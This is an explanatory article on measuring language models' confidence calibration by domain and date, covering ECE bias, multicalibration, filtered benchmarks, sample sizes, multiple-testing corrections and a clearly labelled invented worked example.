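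Grouping questions by their correct answer can make even a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for models that detect harmful content, reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.030 for Llama 3.1 8B on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones. The model flags too much, so it is nearly always right about harmful items and often wrong about harmless ones. Its pooled ECE of 0.368 shows that it is badly calibrated, but some of the gap between the two groups comes from the grouping itself.

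### Correcting confidence group by group

Multicalibration can also repair confidence scores. An algorithm finds the combination of group and confidence level that contributes most to the error, based on the number of answers and the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. It replaces the confidence there with the observed accuracy and repeats the process until no large gap is left. In the opening example, it would change 80% to 90% in the first domain and to 70% in the second, lowering the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.15.

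Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, applied the idea to language models. They worried that a model could be calibrated overall yet underconfident about US state capitals and overconfident about citations to mathematics papers. They formed groups by clustering similar questions and by having a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt. The method tends to overfit because a small group may have only a few answers at a given confidence level. One of their remedies is to correct the confidence scores of all answers at or below a given level together.

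Fedorova and colleagues compared different ways of grouping Qwen3-8B's answers. The table gives Brier scores on new questions, where lower is better:

| Groups used for the correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group for everything | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Features of the written reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
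| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

On three of the four benchmarks, signs of hesitation and similar features of the reasoning were more useful than the topic. Corrections based only on those features also improved calibration within topics. Some apparent differences between domains may therefore come from how often the model hesitates in each. PopQA was the exception, perhaps because it repeats a few kinds of question, such as a country's capital or a film's director, and these kinds differ greatly in difficulty.

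Dates are harder to infer than domains from the text of a question. Someone who asks who runs a company doesn't mention when the last chief executive left. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which multicalibrates models that choose the better of two answers, proves that an algorithm can guarantee a low error for a group if it receives the group's label directly. If it has to rely on a numerical summary of the text, part of the error can remain, however well the algorithm works. Testers should therefore attach domain and date labels to every question.

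### How many questions each group needs

If a model's true accuracy in a group is a, the number of questions needed to measure it to within E, with 95% confidence, is about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, a(1-a)}{E^2}$$

Measuring a group's accuracy to within 5 percentage points takes 246 questions if the accuracy is 80%. Six domains and five date bands make 30 groups, or about 7,400 questions in total. At 50% accuracy, each group needs 385 questions. The difference between two groups has a wider margin of error, about 7 points with 246 questions in each.

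These numbers apply only if the questions are independent. Ten questions about the same court case provide less information than ten about different cases, because a model that was not trained on text about the case will probably miss them all.

A model can answer 7,400 questions quickly, but writing them may take a long time. Pęzik and colleagues checked about 8,400 machine-written news questions by hand and kept 1,713. At that rate, a tester would have to read about 36,000 candidates to get 7,400. In some domains, databases make this much less work. Qian and colleagues built a pool of 20,972 dated facts about US finance from public records and sampled their questions from it.

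Measuring discrimination takes more questions than measuring overconfidence, because a precise AUROC estimate requires enough wrong answers. Cacioli used 250 questions per subject group, which is enough to measure accuracy to within about 5 points. But those questions produced so few wrong answers that the typical 95% interval for AUROC was 0.20 wide, or two fifths of the range from chance (0.5) to a perfect score (1.0).

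### Why small groups look badly calibrated

ECE has a further problem in small groups, which is that even a perfectly calibrated model gets a score above zero. In each bin, or group of answers with similar confidence, luck makes accuracy a little too high or too low, and because ECE ignores the direction of the gap, these chance differences add up instead of cancelling. For a perfectly calibrated model with confidence p and n answers in a bin, the expected gap is about

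$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 25 answers per bin at 80% confidence, the standard error of a bin's accuracy is 0.08, and sampling noise alone produces an average gap between accuracy and confidence of about 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064. Confidences spread evenly between 50% and 100% give almost the same result. A domain with 250 questions in ten bins would therefore have an ECE of about 0.064 even if the model were perfectly calibrated. The whole benchmark, with 7,500 questions in the same ten bins, would have an ECE of about 0.012, so every domain would look worse calibrated than the benchmark.

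*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) measured this bias by simulating image classifiers with known true calibration error. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. Bins with equal numbers of answers gave more accurate estimates than bins of equal width.

The bias matters less when a model is badly calibrated, because chance seldom reverses the direction of a large gap between confidence and accuracy. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) drew random subsets of a gender-bias test and calculated the ECE of one model, DeepSeek-8B, on each. The average ECE fell only from 0.263 with 50 questions to 0.240 with 500. The ECE from a single subset of 50 was much less reliable than the average, with a standard deviation of 0.038.

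A tester can use simulation to estimate the expected calibration error (ECE) of a perfectly calibrated model. The tester keeps the model's confidences but replaces the real outcomes with random ones, so that an answer given at 70% confidence has a 70% chance of being marked correct. Repeating this a thousand times and calculating ECE each time shows how high it can get by chance alone.

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) estimates calibration error without using bins. The method fits a correction to the model's confidences on some answers and measures how much it helps on the rest. A correction that captures only noise won't help. On average the estimate is at or below the true error, which makes it a useful companion to binned ECE. Berta and colleagues prove that no method can be free of bias in general. Their method can also measure overconfidence and underconfidence separately.

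Signed overconfidence doesn't have this problem, because random errors in either direction cancel on average. It is therefore the safer measure for a small group, although overconfidence on some questions can offset underconfidence on others and hide both.

### Benchmarks built from models' mistakes

Adding more questions won't remove the bias in a calibration test if the test maker chose them because models got them wrong. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) describes the extreme case, where the test includes only questions that the model answers incorrectly. Its accuracy on those questions is zero, so any confidence above zero looks like overconfidence, even if the model is perfectly calibrated on the full set.

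Some benchmarks use a milder version of this filter. They keep questions that some earlier model got wrong, and then test other models. Suppose the filter keeps a share b of the questions that the tested model would get right and a larger share a of those it would get wrong. If the model was calibrated before the filter, its accuracy at confidence p afterwards is

$$p' = \frac{p\,b}{p\,b + (1-p)\,a}$$

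The filter multiplies the odds of a right answer by b/a, where b is the share of right answers it keeps and a is the share of wrong answers it keeps. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions at 80% confidence and gets 800 right and 200 wrong. If the filter keeps 150 of the right answers and 150 of the wrong ones, b/a is one quarter, and the odds fall from 4:1 to 1:1. Accuracy on the filtered questions is then 50%, so a perfectly calibrated model looks 30 points overconfident.

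The filter also distorts comparisons between domains. If b/a is one quarter for law and one half for chemistry, the filter alone makes the same calibrated model look 30 points overconfident in law and 13 in chemistry.

Humanity's Last Exam tests expert knowledge and also reports calibration error. It excludes proposed questions that leading models could answer when the test was being built. Its results are good evidence about which of two models is less overconfident on the remaining questions, but not about how overconfident either is on expert questions in general.

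OpenAI selected SimpleQA's questions to be hard for its own GPT-4 models, which affects the earlier finding that GPT-4o was 87% confident on SimpleQA and 31% right. If GPT-4o had been calibrated on the unfiltered questions, the filter would have had to keep questions GPT-4o got wrong about 15 times as often as those it got right to produce that result. Such a strong filter is possible, since GPT-4o probably misses many of the same questions as the models used to choose them. The 56-point gap therefore doesn't measure how overconfident GPT-4o is about obscure facts in general.

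Filtering questions based on earlier models' mistakes affects calibration results less as models improve. If a newer model gets 97% of the remaining questions right, its average confidence can exceed its accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. Weaker models may still look worse calibrated than they would on a random sample, because their mistakes are more like the ones used to choose the questions.

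Test makers can correct for a filter if they keep a random sample of the rejected questions. In the example above, the model correctly answers 150 of the 300 questions that were kept and 650 of the 700 that were rejected. If the test makers add back a random 100 of the rejected questions and count each one seven times, the estimated accuracy returns to about 80%.

### A protocol for domains and dates

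The following steps deal with these problems and with those that came up in the human studies.

1. Draw questions at random from a defined population, such as every ruling by a country's appeal courts in a given year. This avoids the trick questions that inflated overconfidence in people. The definition should be public, because it limits what the results mean. In Pęzik and colleagues' benchmark, for instance, just over half of the questions come from two British newspapers, the *Independent* and the *Daily Mail*.

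2. Fix the groups before looking at any results, and define them by what is known when someone asks the question. A tester who tries enough groupings will eventually find one that looks alarming. Methods such as the one in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) search for badly calibrated regions automatically. They can suggest new groups, but the tester should then check those groups on new questions.

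3. Place each date relative to the model's own measured boundary for that kind of fact. A question about March 2024 is old for one model and past the limit for another, and the stated cutoff can be wrong by a year or more. For facts that change, use the date on which the answer last changed. Locate the boundary with separate questions. Otherwise an unlucky run of wrong answers could set the boundary and then also count as evidence of overconfidence after it.

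4. Record the popularity of each question's subject separately from its date. Recent events have had less time to appear in the training text, so without this step "recent" partly means "rarely mentioned". Wikipedia page views are a convenient measure, but an event from 2015 has had years to collect them. Counting views in the first month after each event makes old and new events more comparable.

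5. Estimate difficulty on one random half of each group's questions and overconfidence on the other half. Otherwise luck can create a substantial link between the two. Among 30 equally hard groups of 246 questions, the one with the lowest score will be about 5 points below its true accuracy by luck, and will look 5 points more overconfident than it is. The halves can then swap roles, as in the analysis by Juslin and colleagues, so that no data go to waste.

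6. To separate difficulty from other causes, compare domains at matched accuracy, using the halves set aside for difficulty. Juslin and colleagues warn that matching two sets of unequal average difficulty can itself mislead, because an extreme score is partly luck. Matching on separate questions avoids this. If two domains have no range of accuracy in common, the tester should report that no comparison is possible.

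7. Report signed overconfidence, discrimination and abstention together, and get a best guess for every question the model declines. A model can otherwise look well calibrated by answering only the easiest questions. Matta and colleagues, for example, left out refusals, so their calibration figures cover only attempted answers. The report should also name the method used to obtain confidence. For one Qwen model on SimpleQA, they found a root-mean-square calibration error of 0.78 for stated confidence and 0.25 for agreement between samples.

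8. Renew the recent questions, but keep the old ones as well. Lai and Huang recommend running a fixed set again to see how models change, and adding a new set to cover later events. They report the two separately, because replacing questions changes their difficulty as well as their dates. A set that falls after one model's boundary may fall before the next model's, and then it shows whether calibration improves once the facts are in the training text.

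### Guarding against false alarms

Anyone who tests 30 groups will probably find at least one that looks miscalibrated by chance. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a perfectly calibrated model will fail 1.5 of the 30 tests on average and has a 79% chance of failing at least one.

Statisticians require stronger evidence when there are more tests. Holm's method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. For 30 tests, it compares the smallest with 0.05/30, the next with 0.05/29, and so on, stopping at the first one that is too large. Cacioli used this method when testing whether models from the same developer have similar patterns in which subjects their confidence is most informative. Of six model families, Anthropic's, Qwen's and Google's Gemini had p-values below 0.05 (0.003, 0.018 and 0.019), but only Anthropic's remained significant after the correction.

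The correction makes real problems harder to detect. In a group of 246 questions with 80% accuracy, a gap of 5 points is normally significant. If this is the first of 30 tests, the gap has to be 8 points. A 5-point gap would then need about 630 questions per group to be significant, so it is better to test a few groups that matter than every possible combination.

Small groups need care because they can look miscalibrated by chance. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, sort a group's answers by confidence and keep a running total of outcome minus confidence, divided by the size of the group. Their measure is the distance between the highest and lowest points of that total. They divide it by the noise expected in a perfectly calibrated group of the same size, so a small group has to be further off to stand out. Without this last step, their results were mostly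 noise. *Calibration of P-values for calibration and for deviation of a subpopulation* (2022) shows how to turn such measures into p-values, which a tester can correct for multiple comparisons with Holm's method.

Significance tests only help to decide whether a group is miscalibrated at all. To estimate by how much, a better tool is partial pooling, which moves each group's result towards the average of all groups, and moves the least certain results furthest:

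$$\text{estimate} = \text{average} + w\,(\text{group result} - \text{average}), \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

Here s is the standard error of the group's result and τ is the standard deviation of the real differences between groups. The tester can estimate τ² by subtracting the average s² from the variance of the observed results.

Suppose average overconfidence is 8 points, τ is 5 points, and one group shows 20 points. If that group has 246 questions at 80% accuracy, s is about 2.6, w is 0.79, and the estimate is 17.5 points. With only 40 questions, s is 6.3, w is 0.38, and the estimate is 12.6 points. Pooling can understate an exceptional problem in a small group, so the unpooled figure should appear beside the estimate.

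Neither method protects against a misleading set of questions, which can produce a large and statistically significant gap. The best safeguard is to test the flagged groups again on newly drawn questions. If three of 30 groups are flagged, the second test needs only a tenth as many questions as the first.

### A worked example

Every figure in this table is invented. The table shows one model's results on four-option questions about law and sport, with 500 questions in each row. The first accuracy column comes from the half used to estimate difficulty, and the remaining results come from the other half. Accuracy and confidence include the model's best guesses on questions it declined. An asterisk marks overconfidence or underconfidence that remains significant after Holm's correction for 12 tests.

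| Subject | Date relative to the measured boundary | Right, difficulty half | Right, test half | Confidence | Overconfidence, in points | AUROC | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law, well known | Over 2 years before | 93% | 92% | 88% | −4 | 0.78 | 2% |
| Law, well known | Up to 2 years before | 79% | 80% | 84% | +4 | 0.74 | 6% |
| Law, well known | After | 26% | 27% | 60% | +33* | 0.53 | 35% |
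| Law, obscure | Over 2 years before | 61% | 60% | 78% | +18* | 0.69 | 10% |
| Law, obscure | Up to 2 years before | 45% | 44% | 74% | +30* | 0.63 | 14% |
| Law, obscure | After | 24% | 25% | 57% | +32* | 0.50 | 38% |
| Sport, well known | Over 2 years before | 91% | 92% | 86% | −6* | 0.80 | 3% |
| Sport, well known | Up to 2 years before | 82% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.77 | 8% |
| Sport, well known | After | 25% | 28% | 33% | +5 | 0.54 | 90% |
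| Sport, obscure | Over 2 years before | 60% | 60% | 66% | +6 | 0.74 | 22% |
| Sport, obscure | Up to 2 years before | 43% | 44% | 54% | +10* | 0.70 | 40% |
| Sport, obscure | After | 27% | 24% | 28% | +4 | 0.51 | 95% |

The model is about 55% accurate in both domains, but it is 19 points overconfident about law and 3 about sport, so its average overconfidence of 11 points describes neither domain well. The two rows for obscure facts from over two years before the boundary are matched in difficulty, yet overconfidence is 12 points higher for law, with a margin of about 9 points either way, so difficulty alone can't explain that gap.

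After the boundary, the model does no better than chance in either domain. Its confidence falls almost to 25% in sport, where it declines nearly every question, but stays close to 60% in law, where it declines about a third. The developer should find out why the model's caution about recent sport doesn't extend to recent law before paying to train it on more law.
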